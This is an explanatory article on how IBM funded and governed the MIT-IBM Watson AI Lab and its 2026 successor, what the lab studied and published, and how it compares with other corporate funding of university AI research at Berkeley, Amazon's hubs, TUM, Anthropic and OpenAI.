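# The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and the debate over company funding of university AI research

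## How IBM and MIT funded and governed the lab

The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab was an artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory that IBM, the American computer company, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran together in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 2017 to 2026. IBM pledged $240 million over ten years to create it. In April 2026 the partners turned it into the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab, which studies quantum computing as well as AI. The lab is one case in a wider dispute about company money in universities. Supporters say companies bring data, computers and practical problems to work on. Critics say a funder can influence what academics study without intending to and without forbidding anything. Whether that criticism fits this lab depends partly on who paid for what and who chose the projects.

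A joint lab is a research unit that a company and a university fund, staff or govern together. Company money more often reaches a campus as a gift or as sponsored research. *Gifts vs. Grants* (Canizares, Nessralla and colleagues, 2017), a training presentation for MIT staff, explains how the university distinguishes the two. A donor may name a topic for a gift, such as nanotechnology, but MIT keeps some discretion over the spending, owes the donor no research results and does not return unspent money. Sponsored research is university research that an outside body pays for under a contract that sets the work, budget and rights. The sponsor typically sees a detailed budget, receives reports, may gain rights to inventions and gets unspent money back. The principal investigator, or PI, is the researcher who leads a funded project and is responsible for it.

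In a joint lab, the company provides its own scientists as well as money, and it shares in the decisions. "We don't just give money to universities and hope good things happen," David Cox, IBM's director of the lab, said in IBM Research's *Building the future of computing, together*. The lab's individual awards to MIT researchers are still sponsored research, though, with milestones and deliverables.

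IBM and MIT announced their agreement on September 7, 2017. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' announcement, more than 100 scientists, professors and students would work on the MIT campus and at IBM's nearby research offices in Kendall Square. The lab's scientists would publish their work and contribute to open-source releases, and the partners would encourage MIT faculty and students to start companies based on the lab's inventions. Anantha Chandrakasan, then dean of MIT's School of Engineering, negotiated for the university. In a *3Q* interview published by MIT News the same day, he said he hoped to use the lab "as a template for many other interactions with industry."

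MIT made other comparable deals. By 2019 the insurer Liberty Mutual had committed $25 million over five years to AI research at the university, though IBM's pledge was nearly ten times as large. The Liberty Mutual program had its own call for proposals, and its first round drew 23 proposals and led to seven grants worth $2 million (MIT, 2020).

### Where the money went

The 2017 announcement described the $240 million as support for research by both IBM and MIT scientists, not as a payment to MIT. It gave no split between the two groups.

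The pledge averages $24 million a year. MIT (2021) reported a "total spend volume" of $9.4 million for the lab in the academic year 2020–21, about 39% of that average. Of this, $8.1 million was research money that the investigators' home departments administered. The figure for the year before was $6.4 million.

The gap between $24 million and $9.4 million does not show that IBM fell short of its pledge. The lower figure comes from a university's report and probably omits IBM's own spending, above all the pay of the 60 IBM researchers then working on lab projects. The gap comes to about $243,000 per researcher, a believable yearly cost for a senior scientist with an office and equipment, although some of the 60 may have given the lab only part of their time. The lower figure may also omit donated equipment. MIT (2019) recorded a supercomputer worth nearly $12 million that IBM gave the university,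 along with $800,000 in cloud-computing credits, but it is unclear whether IBM counted either toward the pledge. IBM also did not promise to spend the same amount every year.

Some of the $9.4 million may have come from other companies, in which case IBM itself contributed less to MIT's research that year than the total suggests. It is fairly clear that about $8 million of research money passed through MIT departments in 2020–21, or about $81,000 for each of the roughly 100 active projects.

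The other companies paid to join the lab as corporate members and co-fund projects. The first four, which joined in 2019, were Samsung, the medical device maker Boston Scientific, the construction technology firm Nexplore and the financial data provider Refinitiv. Cox imagined that such partners might eventually double the $240 million IBM had pledged, according to Xconomy's *New Deals May Double $240M Funding For MIT-IBM AI Lab, Director Says*, but he declined to disclose what they paid. By mid-2021 seven members had brought in $30 million, an eighth of IBM's pledge and an average of about $4.3 million each. By comparison, the MIT Quest for Intelligence, a campus-wide research program, charged its corporate members between $275,000 and $5 million a year.

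In return for their money, members of the MIT-IBM lab got one to five active sponsored projects, tools that IBM's software engineers adapted to their business, and opportunities to meet MIT students. The lab's *2021-2022 Annual Report* (2022) described membership as co-investment in exchange for intellectual property, including licenses to selected inventions, and invited companies to "drive project direction around your use cases and data." The form in the lab's *MIT IBM Watson AI Lab Project Report* (2026) accordingly has a section for member projects, where investigators describe the member's use case and list the code they delivered to the member.

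That is close to what a sponsor would buy under an ordinary research contract, and it applied to a good part of the lab's work. MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *2023-2024 Annual Report* (2025) counted more than 80 projects that members had co-funded. MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab* gives a total of just over 210 projects over the lab's whole life. The two sources may define a project differently, but the counts suggest that members co-funded roughly a third or more of the lab's projects while spending much less than IBM.

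### How a proposal became a project

Researchers submitted proposals in response to a call, and experts from MIT and IBM reviewed each one. The lab's leaders then took the proposals to a steering committee for advice and ranked them, and the two chairs made the final awards. In 2021 the committee had four members. Antonio Torralba, a professor of computer science, and Daniel Huttenlocher, dean of the college of computing, represented MIT. Lisa Amini and Jeffrey Welser, both research directors, represented IBM. The chairs were Chandrakasan for MIT and Dario Gil for IBM.

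This arrangement was formally balanced, but the committee only advised, so the decision lay with the two chairs, one from each partner. MIT's report gives no rule for resolving a disagreement between them. If both had to agree, either partner could block any project.

IBM also influenced the choice of projects in a way that the formal steps don't show. In 2019 Cox told Xconomy, in *A Glimpse of A.I.’s Future?*, that the lab relied "heavily" on people in IBM's business units to help determine which proposals deserved investment. Cox added that they discussed hard problems and not just profits. That may well be right, since people who sell software to hospitals and banks know where it fails. But a business unit is badly placed to notice hard, important problems that don't affect IBM's customers.

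The leadership could also shape proposals before anyone wrote them. According to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *2022-2023 Annual Report* (2023), the lab invited researchers to a meeting about that year's proposal process and its "marked shift" toward generative AI, applied machine learning and foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. Most AI laboratories made the same shift at that time, so it is weak evidence of IBM's influence in particular, but the meeting does show that applicants knew what the lab wanted.

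The lab's published counts give a rough idea of the competition:

| Period | Proposals | Awards | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| First call alone (Xconomy) | 186 | 49 | 26% |
| First two years (MIT) | 253 | 83 | 33% |
| First three years (MIT) | more than 330 | 93 | 28% |
| First four years (MIT) | more than 330 | 125 | 38% |

The last figure is probably too high. MIT reported the same "more than 330" proposals in 2020 and 2021, while the number of grants rose by 32. Either nearly all the new grants went to old proposals or, more likely, nobody updated the proposal count. A success rate of about a third is a safer estimate, and would mean that the selectors rejected about two-thirds of the proposals.

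### The two-investigator rule

The successor lab's first call, MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *Call for Proposals* (2026), requires every project to have both an MIT PI and an IBM PI, and allows only MIT and IBM personnel to take part. Projects last one year, with budgets of $150,000 to $300,000. Applicants had from May 4 to June 15, 2026 to submit a five-page proposal with milestones and deliverables, for projects starting September 1. They must also help review other submissions. The lab expects to make two calls a year.

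Only part of this money goes to the research itself, because applicants must include MIT's full research overhead, a charge for buildings and administration, in their budgets. In 2017 that charge was 59% of most direct costs. If it applied to every item at that rate, a $300,000 budget would leave about $189,000 for research.

The one-year term is also a change. The old lab's grants ranged from one year of seed money to several years of funding, and in 2020–21 it launched two large, long-term "signature projects". Cox has argued, in IBM Research's *IBM charts a new research path with MIT*, that a ten-year commitment matters because it lets relationships develop. That commitment gives the institutions security but doesn't extend to a professor with a one-year award, who must list what earlier awards from the lab produced when applying for another.

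Projects normally paired people from MIT and IBM long before 2026. Cox said in 2019 that each institution provided at least one person per project. Because this pairing is a condition of entry, it affects which research questions reach the reviewers.

In a hypothetical case, an MIT professor suspects that Granite, IBM's family of language models, gives worse answers to people who write in certain dialects of English. She wants to audit it by testing it independently and publishing the failures. To apply to the lab, she must first find an IBM researcher to co-lead the study. The first person she asks has no time. The second likes the subject but would rather develop a method for improving Granite than publish its faults, and the third wonders how a manager would react. She can ask the lab to help her find a partner, but the contact for these requests, Kenney Ng, is also an IBM scientist. If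 she finds nobody, she can't apply, so the lab has no rejection to record. If she agrees to the second researcher's project, the lab gains useful work on fairness, but the audit never happens. Neither outcome requires anyone at IBM to ban a question or edit a paper.

The rule limits what the lab studies, but the professor could still do the audit with other money. It restricts research elsewhere at MIT only to the extent that researchers can't find other funding.

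Cox gave the lab's best reply before any critic had raised this example. In an early 2018 interview with Xconomy, *Chasing A.I. Breakthroughs*, he explained that MIT and IBM researchers propose projects together and that the ideas "bubble up from the two organizations organically." The leaders might suggest a change of focus or scope, but they did not assign topics. The pairing rule also applies to both sides, so an IBM scientist who wants to pursue a project needs a willing professor. Inside partners can also provide access to models and data that an outside auditor would never get.

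The lab did approve research on the weaknesses of AI. Navid Azizan of MIT worked with Hao Wang and Kristjan Greenewald of IBM on ways to tell when a foundation model's output cannot be trusted. But their project studied foundation models in general, a more comfortable subject for a company than defects in its own products.

Cox's reply is a good answer to the charge that IBM dictated topics, but it does not address the point about the missing proposal. Even if researchers are free to suggest their own ideas, those ideas may come only from researchers who found a partner. Cox has also described an MIT faculty member who likes working with IBM because it drives him toward interesting problems. That may be excellent for the science, but it is also a clear case of a company influencing which questions a professor chooses to work on.

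By 2025, most of the lab's portfolio served IBM, its members or "real-world applications," according to MIT's *Creating AI that matters* (2025). Filtering proposals this way would produce that result, but so would the lab doing the work it was founded to do. Knowing the subjects of the failed proposals would help distinguish between the two explanations, but MIT's yearly reports give only the number of those proposals.

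### The 2026 successor

IBM and MIT signed a new ten-year agreement in April 2026, more than a year before the first one was due to end. They renamed the lab and widened its scope to AI, algorithms and quantum computing. Quantum computing uses the physics of very small systems to tackle certain problems that would take ordinary computers too long to solve. IBM plans to devote roughly half of the research portfolio to AI and half to quantum-related work, with substantial overlap.

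The leadership changed only partly when the lab was renamed. MIT Schwarzman College of Computing and IBM's *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab launches to shape the future of AI* lists Chandrakasan, by then MIT's provost, as MIT chair and Huttenlocher as co-chair. Jay Gambetta, the director of IBM Research, became IBM chair, a post that Gil and later Sriram Raghavan had held at the old lab. Cox and Aude Oliva, the MIT director, stayed on. Each of the three areas has one lead from MIT and one from IBM, extending to management the pairing already used for individual projects. Ng, the contact for applicants looking for a partner, is IBM's lead for AI.

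No funding figure for the new lab is public. IBM and MIT highlighted a $240 million figure for the old lab in 2017, but their 2026 announcements give the length of the new agreement without an amount. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether half of the new portfolio means more or less money for AI research at MIT than the old lab provided.

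## What the lab studied, what it published and whom it trained

In 2017, IBM and MIT gave the lab four research areas, which MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) listed in its announcement, *IBM and MIT to pursue joint research in artificial intelligence*. They were AI algorithms; the "physics of AI", meaning new hardware and links with quantum computing; applications in industries such as health care and cybersecurity; and "shared prosperity", the study of how AI could benefit more people and countries economically. The successor lab's 2026 call for proposals lists only AI, algorithms and quantum computing.

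On paper, then, the lab dropped the area with the least obvious commercial value to IBM. It promoted one in which IBM plans to deliver a fault-tolerant computer, meaning one that can work despite its own errors, by 2029. The comparison looks different with a date in the middle, which MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Annual Report* (2024) supplies:

| Theme | 2017 plan | 2023–24 work | 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
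| AI methods | Learning continuously and from limited data | Language models, image and sound, AI agents | Small, modular language models |
| Hardware and physics | Analog AI chips, AI combined with quantum computing | Models designed to suit particular chips | Quantum algorithms |
| Applications | Health care, cybersecurity | Drug discovery, pricing, measuring blood vessels | Materials, chemistry, finance, weather |
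| Economy and society | Shared prosperity, ethics | Cost of automating jobs, racial bias | No separate area |

The lab continued to study the economic effects of AI well after 2017. Its researchers found more than 400 tasks that computer vision could take over from workers, though most were not worth automating at current costs. A professor could still propose such a study in 2026 under the heading of AI, since a short call for proposals need not list every topic. Cox told IBM Research that the lab also had a few quantum computing projects at the start, mostly theoretical.

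The bigger change was the turn to language models. In 2020–21, the lab's two signature projects both tried to combine neural networks with explicit rules, one through the structure of human languages and the other through symbolic programs. By 2023–24, eight of the 11 projects the lab spotlighted involved language models or other foundation models. Most of the field was making the same shift, so a fair test of IBM's influence would compare the lab's professors with similar MIT professors who had no IBM funding, before and after 2022. The lab's reports don't include such a comparison.

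Some evidence ties the lab's research more closely to IBM. Cox and Oliva wrote in 2024 that a significant portion of the lab's portfolio had led to improvements in Granite, IBM's family of language models, and in watsonx, its AI platform for businesses. An industry-wide trend explains why professors studied language models, but not why their results were used to improve IBM's models.

### Compressing language models

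One project that served IBM's products aimed to reduce the memory needed to run a language model. A model consists largely of billions of numbers called weights, and developers commonly store each one in 16 bits. A model with 8 billion weights then needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, but storing each weight in 4 bits reduces that to about 4 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

Four bits can represent only 16 values. A simple method divides each weight by a fixed step and rounds the result to a whole number between −7 and 7. The step must be large enough to fit the largest weight in the group into that range. If a group contains the weights 0.3, −0.4 and 7, the step must be 1, and rounding turns the first two weights into zero.

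Lab researchers Song Han and Chuang Gan worked on two methods that reduce this damage, AWQ and SmoothQuant. AWQ runs sample text through the model to find the weights that multiply large incoming values, because rounding errors do the most harm there. It multiplies those weights by some factor before rounding and divides the incoming values by the same factor, so that the exact product stays the same. A weight of −0.4 would normally round to 0, an error of 0.4. With a factor of 2, it becomes −0.8, rounds to −1 and has the effect of −0.5, an error of only 0.1. Too large a factor can make a weight the largest in its group, which forces coarser rounding on all the others. SmoothQuant uses similar scaling to shrink extreme incoming values, so that the model can round those too.

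In one case, the lab says, the team cut a model's memory use to a quarter and tripled its speed while preserving its performance. One application was a Granite model that translates Cobol, an old programming language that banks and governments still use, into Java. IBM has sold computers to such customers for decades, so this work seems to serve its business very directly.

The research question was older than this use, however. Ji Lin, a doctoral student in the group, had been shrinking image-recognition models to run on microcontrollers. He found that large language models were also limited by memory rather than computation, and that much of the earlier work applied to them. This history fits Cox's account that ideas came from the researchers. It also fits a milder version of the critics' case, that a company gives more money and computing power to a professor's useful questions, even though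 it doesn't invent them.

Other projects were closer to IBM's own plans from the start. Jonathan Ragan-Kelley of MIT and Rameswar Panda of IBM redesigned language models to make better use of specialized hardware, including IBM's NorthPole chip. Panda cited watsonx, where the team mainly looks for business applications, to explain why processing longer documents is valuable.

### Safety and fairness

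The lab also studied whether people can rely on AI systems. The project by Azizan, Wang and Greenewald on trusting foundation models tried to distinguish a model's doubt about facts from ordinary variation in its wording. If someone asks a model for the capital of Australia several times, a crude measure of disagreement would count "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" as different answers, just as it would "Canberra" and "Sydney". The researchers looked for signals in the model's intermediate layers that would separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

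Maohao Shen, a doctoral student, worked on the related problem of calibration. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Shen developed a method for adjusting a language model's confidence, and IBM has used it in developing its foundation models. The work served both safety and product research, because customers such as banks won't pay for a model that gives wrong answers with high confidence.

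Irene Ko, another doctoral student, studied guarantees against altered inputs. A small change to an image, too slight for a person to notice, can make a classifier give the wrong answer. A certified radius is a distance within which no change to the input can alter the classifier's answer. Randomized smoothing is one way to obtain it. The method adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the winning answer has a probability *p* above one half, the standard formula for the radius is:

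*r* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.5, the radius is about 0.64 if *p* is 0.9 and about 1.16 if *p* is 0.99. Researchers can only estimate *p* from a sample of noisy copies, so in practice the guarantee holds only with high probability.

Ko found that smoothing significantly reduced fairness among classes, the categories that a classifier chooses between. This is probably because noise pushes inputs from a small category across its boundary more often than inputs from a large one. Smoothing could therefore make a system harder to fool overall but worse at recognizing particular things. The lab featured this result in its annual report, although it is awkward for anyone selling robustness as a feature.

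Jessy Han's work on criminal justice is the clearest evidence against a purely commercial agenda. Han, a doctoral student mentored by Devavrat Shah and Greenewald, studied racial disparities in reoffending and the effect of COMPAS, a widely used score that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. Critics have argued that the score is biased. She borrowed survival analysis from medicine, where researchers use it to study how long patients live after treatment. For people leaving prison, the method accounts for when a new arrest happens, while a yes-or-no measure treats an arrest after one month the same as one after three years.

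Han also pointed out that bystanders and police make many decisions before an arrest. If police stop one group more often, that group will appear to reoffend more even if it behaves no differently. She wanted a definition of racial bias precise enough to measure in real data.

This work seems unlikely to give IBM anything to sell, but COMPAS is not an IBM product. The project is good evidence that the lab would support criticism of an AI system in public use, and weaker evidence that it would support the hypothetical audit of Granite described earlier.

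The lab's researchers studied several other safety questions, including when people should rely on or ignore an AI assistant, how to protect health data on phones from theft, and how privacy methods affect later medical decisions. Zhang-Wei Hong, then a doctoral student, worked on curiosity-driven exploration, which can generate test cases that expose a language model's failures. None of the 11 projects spotlighted in 2023–24 was mainly about models that deceive their overseers or help people build weapons. But those 11 are a small and flattering selection, and the lab's papers may well include work on both topics.

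### Papers, patents and ownership

By MIT's count, the lab's projects led to more than 1,500 peer-reviewed articles between 2017 and 2026, about seven per project. They also led to 61 patent disclosures, which are reports of inventions that might merit a patent. The lab's industry members put 54 of its innovations to use. That figure probably leaves out uses by IBM, the lab's main funder, so it doesn't measure what IBM gained.

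In 2021 MIT reported a much lower count of 130 peer-reviewed papers written jointly by MIT and IBM researchers, including 30 from the previous year. At that pace the total would have reached only about 280 by 2026. Output may have grown, but the larger figure probably also includes papers from lab projects that had no IBM author, so the two counts can't be used to calculate a growth rate. The 30 patents the lab had submitted by 2021 also can't be compared directly with the 61 disclosures, because inventors can disclose an invention without anyone filing for a patent.

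The lab published so much that IBM is unlikely to have routinely kept results secret, and MIT's rules would have made that difficult. MIT Research Administration Services' *MIT Standard Terms and Policies* bars sponsors from restricting publication, on the ground that the campus does only fundamental research. A sponsor may do a limited review to protect its proprietary information, and may have a paper delayed briefly while someone applies for a patent. However, MIT's *14.1 Research Policy and Research Support* allows the university to accept restrictions in some cases.

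The successor lab's call for proposals sets no terms of its own on review or ownership. MIT's general rules are therefore a guide to the lab's practice, though MIT's agreement with IBM could add to them. Those rules cover only what a sponsor can demand of the university. IBM has separate procedures for approving papers by its own employees, and many of the lab's papers have an IBM author because the lab pairs investigators from MIT and IBM.

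The same standard terms also require a researcher to get the sponsor's approval before changing a project's scope or specific aims. This rule is less noticeable but may matter more for the research agenda. For example, a professor who set out to improve a model but became more interested in its failures halfway through would need the sponsor's consent to make those failures the project's new subject. She could still publish whatever she had already found.

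MIT owns inventions that its researchers make with sponsored funds or under a collaboration agreement, according to MIT's *13.1 Intellectual Property*. The university shares any licensing income with the inventors and their departments. Sponsors get access through licenses, described in MIT CSAIL's *Intellectual Property and Sponsored Research*. For software delivered under a project, a sponsor can choose a free, non-exclusive license that covers commercial use. For a patent on an invention made by MIT researchers alone, the sponsor can seek an exclusive or non-exclusive license. The parties can't set the royalty in advance, because US tax rules require a fair market price when the patent becomes available.

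These terms favor IBM less than outright ownership would. Pairing MIT and IBM scientists helps IBM somewhat, because people who work side by side are more likely to invent something jointly. Under US patent law, each co-owner can use a joint invention without paying the other, unless they have agreed otherwise.

### Students and faculty

The lab funded more than 500 students and postdoctoral researchers, some of whom later joined IBM. MIT Physics' *From MIT to IBM, expediting AI and quantum deployment* (September 2026) profiles three of them: Ko, Hong and Srinivasan Arunachalam, a quantum computing researcher and former MIT postdoc. Ko now works on software that monitors a language model's internal signals as it runs and estimates the risk of a false answer or of a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads.

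People also moved from IBM or the joint lab to MIT. Seungwook Han was a research engineer at IBM before starting doctoral research at MIT. Yoon Kim held an MIT-IBM postdoctoral position and then joined the MIT faculty. The lab has not published how many people moved in each direction.

Ko said she worked on trustworthy AI with IBM researchers from the first day of her doctorate "because it was funded by MIT-IBM." The funding influenced what she studied, even though many critics of the industry would like to see more safety research of this kind. The lab also hoped to influence what students learned to use. Its directors wrote that an internship program starting in 2025 would help bring IBM's open-source models and tools into the classroom.

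Young professors described similar effects in *MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab seed to signal*, an MIT Mechanical Engineering article that MIT News also ran in March 2026. The five professors interviewed began working with the lab in the first year they could. Jacob Andreas said that a first project there "let me launch my lab and start recruiting students." Kim called the computing resources transformative for his research. Justin Solomon said that IBM's researchers turned messy engineering problems into mathematical ones that his team could work on. Chuchu Fan, who works on robotics and control, said that her early projects with the lab "largely shaped my own research agenda."

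All five did well, and Andreas now co-leads AI research at the successor lab. The article includes nobody whose proposal failed or whose partnership went badly, so the praise is weak evidence about the typical applicant. Fan's remark is, if anything, more informative, because she meant it as a compliment and had no reason to exaggerate the company's influence.

The direction of that influence is less clear. Andreas's first project was about languages with little written data for training, and Solomon studies geometry, so IBM does not seem to have funded only work that its sales staff could use. But Andreas and Kim both stressed access to computing power at a time when their field suddenly needed far more of it, and Fan said that her work on reasoning in language models would have been impossible without IBM's support. Professors who choose their own questions can still need the company's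 help to answer them.

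## Four other ways companies fund university AI research

How much a professor depends on a company varies with how the company pays. The Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research (BAIR) Open Research Commons brings several companies into one program at the University of California, Berkeley. Each of Amazon's science hubs ties a university to Amazon alone. The Technical University of Munich (TUM) opened an ethics institute in 2019 with a gift from Facebook (now Meta). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, committed $200 million in 2026 to a grant fund for research on AI's economic effects.

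The table compares these arrangements with the MIT-IBM lab. "Not stated" means that the information is not in the announcements and calls for proposals discussed below, though it may be in a contract.

| Arrangement | Who picks the projects? | Must a company researcher take part? | Who owns the results? | Can the company delay publication? | What would go if the company left? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
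| MIT-IBM lab | One chair from each partner | Yes | MIT owns its researchers' inventions; IBM can seek licenses | Briefly, under MIT's general rules | Much of about $8 million a year (2020–21), plus IBM's scientists and computers |
| Berkeley Commons | A Facebook committee, for Facebook's projects | Yes, for Facebook's projects | Berkeley and all member companies | Not stated; Facebook expected open publication | Up to eight Facebook projects a year; other members would remain |
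| Amazon hubs | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated for MIT; $100,000–150,000 per seed award at Washington |
| Munich institute | The institute, with an advisory board | No | Not stated | No, if the gift had no conditions | About €1.3 million a year |
| Anthropic fund | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Usually $5–30 million per project |

### Several companies at Berkeley

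The Commons began in 2019 with Facebook, Amazon, Google, Samsung and the chip company Wave Computing. According to Facebook AI (2019), Facebook and Berkeley planned up to eight joint projects a year for five years. Each project needed a Berkeley student, a Berkeley professor and a Facebook researcher. A Facebook scientific committee, chaired by a Facebook researcher, was responsible for identifying projects that would both help graduate students and have practical impact.

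Formally, this gave Facebook at least as much say over its projects as IBM had at MIT. Wave Computing's announcement in Fierce Electronics, *Partners Accelerate Deep Artificial Intelligence Research*, instead presented the Commons as a place where students lead the design of projects. Both descriptions could be accurate if students designed the projects and the company chose among them. The professor and the student could also refuse to take part, so Facebook could not simply assign them a topic.

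Having several companies in the Commons can protect researchers from the preferences of any one of them. The hypothetical MIT professor who wanted to audit IBM's Granite models needed a partner from IBM itself. A Berkeley professor with an awkward question about Facebook's models might take it to Google or Amazon instead, if they accept such proposals, though a competitor might be too eager to fund an audit of its rival. Adding more companies of the same kind doesn't help with questions that are unwelcome to all of them, such as whether governments should break up large technology companies.

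Berkeley and all the commercial partners share the results and intellectual property of every project, according to the same Wave Computing announcement. A company has little reason to bring a secret product idea to the Commons, because its competitors would share the results. This probably favors work on general methods. The sharing arrangement also fits Facebook's expectation that the teams would publish all their research and release their code, although Facebook's announcement doesn't rule out a delay.

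Facebook credited professors who held posts at both Facebook and Berkeley with helping to create the partnership. One was Jitendra Malik, a research director at Facebook and a founding director of Berkeley's AI lab. Holding both posts is a conflict of interest, meaning a tie that could bias someone's judgement, whether or not it does. Malik argued that the deal would give Berkeley's researchers skilled collaborators, computing power and unusual data. Those are real benefits, but someone with only one employer would have been better placed to judge whether Berkeley was giving up too much for them.

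Berkeley also depends less than MIT on a single partner. Wave Computing filed for bankruptcy in 2020, but the Commons continued, and Clarifai, an AI software company, later joined. Losing Facebook or Google would presumably have done more harm, especially to students who relied on those companies' computers.

### Amazon's gifts and contracts

MIT and Amazon launched their Science Hub in October 2021. Four professors received awards after its first call for projects, and MIT (2022) described the awards as gifts. One went to Yoon Kim, the former MIT-IBM postdoc who also worked with the IBM lab as a professor. A researcher with two company funders can more easily do without either one, though both of Kim's were large technology companies.

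The hub also provides sponsored research funds, which are more controlled than gifts. When MIT announced the hub, it promised additional funds of this kind for projects led by its faculty. A professor could therefore have a gift from Amazon for one project and a contract with Amazon for another.

In its 2026–27 call, Amazon's sister hub at the University of Washington offers principal investigators seed funding of about $100,000 to $150,000 as unrestricted gifts. The university charges 5% on each gift, which would leave about $142,500 of a $150,000 award. An MIT-IBM budget of the same size gives the professor less freedom in spending it and might leave only about $94,000 for research after MIT's overhead.

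A seed project funded by an Amazon gift may later win a renewal or lead to sponsored research with one or more Amazon units. Suppose a professor uses a gift to start a doctoral student on a study of how warehouse robots injure workers. The gift might support the student for a year or two, but a doctorate usually takes about five. When the money runs out, the professor can look for a new funder or ask which Amazon unit would sponsor the next stage. A unit that builds robots may well want the study, because injuries are expensive, but it may prefer a better robot arm. So even though the professor chose the first project freely, there is now a good reason to consider Amazon's interests when choosing the second.

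Amazon also makes gifts outside the hubs, through the Amazon Research Awards. According to its call for proposals, Amazon keeps no intellectual property rights, encourages recipients to publish and assigns each one an Amazon contact who offers advice. These terms address the worry that a funder will own or suppress a result, but Amazon can still choose whom to fund next time.

The ongoing projects MIT lists include video retrieval, robots that handle objects, and machine learning with safety guarantees for autonomous machines. The last is an example of a company funding academic safety research. All three are useful to Amazon, which runs warehouses and a video service, and the company has been open about wanting research it can use. Its robotics technologist Tye Brady said at the launch that he wanted practical solutions with benefits beyond industry and academia.

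The list also shows that Amazon's influence would be hard to separate from that of other companies. Luca Carlone, who leads the safety project, holds a professorship named after Boeing, and Russ Tedrake, who works on the robots, holds one named after Toyota.

### An ethics institute in Munich

Ethics research is a harder case because its conclusions may be about the funder. In January 2019, Facebook promised €6.5 million over five years for an AI ethics institute in Munich. TUM's *New Research Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* confirms the sum. In the *New Statesman* article *Will a £6m Facebook grant compromise the independence*, Williams (2019) wrote that experts who take money from big technology companies should beware of being gagged.

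The institute's director, Christoph Lütge, replied in Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* that a written agreement left the institute "entirely free" to spend the money on any research it liked, and that he would not have accepted the donation otherwise. When the institute opened that October, AIwire's *TUM Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence Officially Opened* (2019) also described the donation as free of conditions. If that is right, Facebook had no contractual power to choose a project or hold back a paper. Facebook (2019) said that the institute would identify its research questions with an advisory board drawn from universities, civil society and industry.

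Lütge also argued that the institute would feel little pressure to please Facebook, because the money would pay for temporary doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, not new permanent professorships. This is a good argument about the university, since TUM would have no permanent salaries to cover when the gift ran out, and Lütge himself had held an endowed chair since 2010. The argument is weaker for the researchers, because a second grant from Facebook could mean another job for a postdoc whose contract ended with the money. Times Higher Education called the grant "initial", which suggests that a second one was at least possible, but the institute was also looking for other backers.

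Even when a gift has no conditions, the donor chooses what to fund. Facebook chose to support this university, this subject and this director, who planned to develop ethical guidelines for the use of AI. A company that fears regulation might prefer guidelines to laws, though the institute's first projects also covered regulatory issues. A better test of the institute's independence would be whether it published work that embarrassed Facebook, and whether Facebook funded it again afterwards.

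### Large grants from Anthropic

Anthropic's fund could support far bigger projects than any of these programs. The company announced the $200 million in June 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pledges $200M to research AI's economic impact* (2026), and published the details in July. Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, according to Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), and the fund will not directly support anything below $1 million. If every grant fell within the usual range, the fund could pay for about seven to 40 projects. Facebook's entire five-year gift to Munich, worth about $7.5 million, would be one of the fund's smaller grants.

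Universities, independent research institutes, policy research organizations and nonprofits experienced in large field experiments may apply. An individual can lead a project only through an institution. This is a big change from Anthropic's first Economic Futures awards, which are now closed. Those awards were worth $10,000 to $50,000, and the company encouraged doctoral students to apply. Anthropic says that many small grants were hard to manage and that large ones can achieve more.

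The proposed research is expensive. One of the fund's five priorities is income support for workers displaced by AI, including long trials that unconditionally pay people enough to live on. Paying 500 people $1,500 a month for three years would cost $27 million, excluding researchers' salaries. The other priorities are AI in the workplace, retraining, ways to give workers a share of AI's profits, and public investment such as guaranteed jobs.

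Anthropic describes the work as external research and wants recipients who will share what they learn publicly at key milestones. It gives speed as the reason, but the practice could also protect researchers, since a disappointing result is hard to hide once the interim figures are public. The published agenda has no other rule on independence. It doesn't specify who chooses the projects, who owns the data, whether Anthropic may review a paper before publication, or what happens if a trial produces a result that Anthropic dislikes. Those terms matter more here than in a $50,000 program, because an institute that has hired staff for a $20 million trial can't easily withdraw.

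OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has given more detail about a much smaller program. In its June 2026 call for economic research, OpenAI (2026) offered investigators a one-time grant of $25,000, another $7,500 a month for an assistant, and access to data on how people use its products. A year-long project would receive $115,000 in total. Researchers design and analyze their studies independently, but they must share intermediate findings with OpenAI and coordinate publication through an agreed review.

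OpenAI says the review is for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The first three reasons are easy to defend when a study uses private data, but "appropriate context" is vague. If an economist found that companies using ChatGPT hired fewer graduates, OpenAI could reasonably ask for a comparison with other companies. It could then keep asking for more, because the call sets no time limit on the review. MIT's standard terms allow a sponsor only a limited review and a brief delay. OpenAI was not looking only for favorable findings, since it also invited research on job losses, market concentration and people who don't benefit from AI.

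A broader objection is that such programs leave out some questions. The political scientist Henry Farrell wrote a *New York Times* article on the subject with Alison Gopnik and James Evans. In *How should social science think about AI?*, Farrell (2026) summarized the article as saying that the AI companies want to smooth the transition to AI more than to question it. He added that he suspects some senior people at these companies hope social science will make an unpopular technology easier to accept.

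Anthropic's agenda partly supports the main criticism. Its purpose is to find ways to prepare society for AI, and many of the proposals Anthropic wants to test come from its own policy framework. None of the listed topics is directly about whether employers should adopt AI more slowly. But the list includes taxes on corporate profits, computing power and automation, some of which Anthropic would presumably have to pay. Anthropic also invites ambitious proposals outside the five priorities, and the first set of grants will show how willing it is to fund them.

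### Disclosure and responsibility

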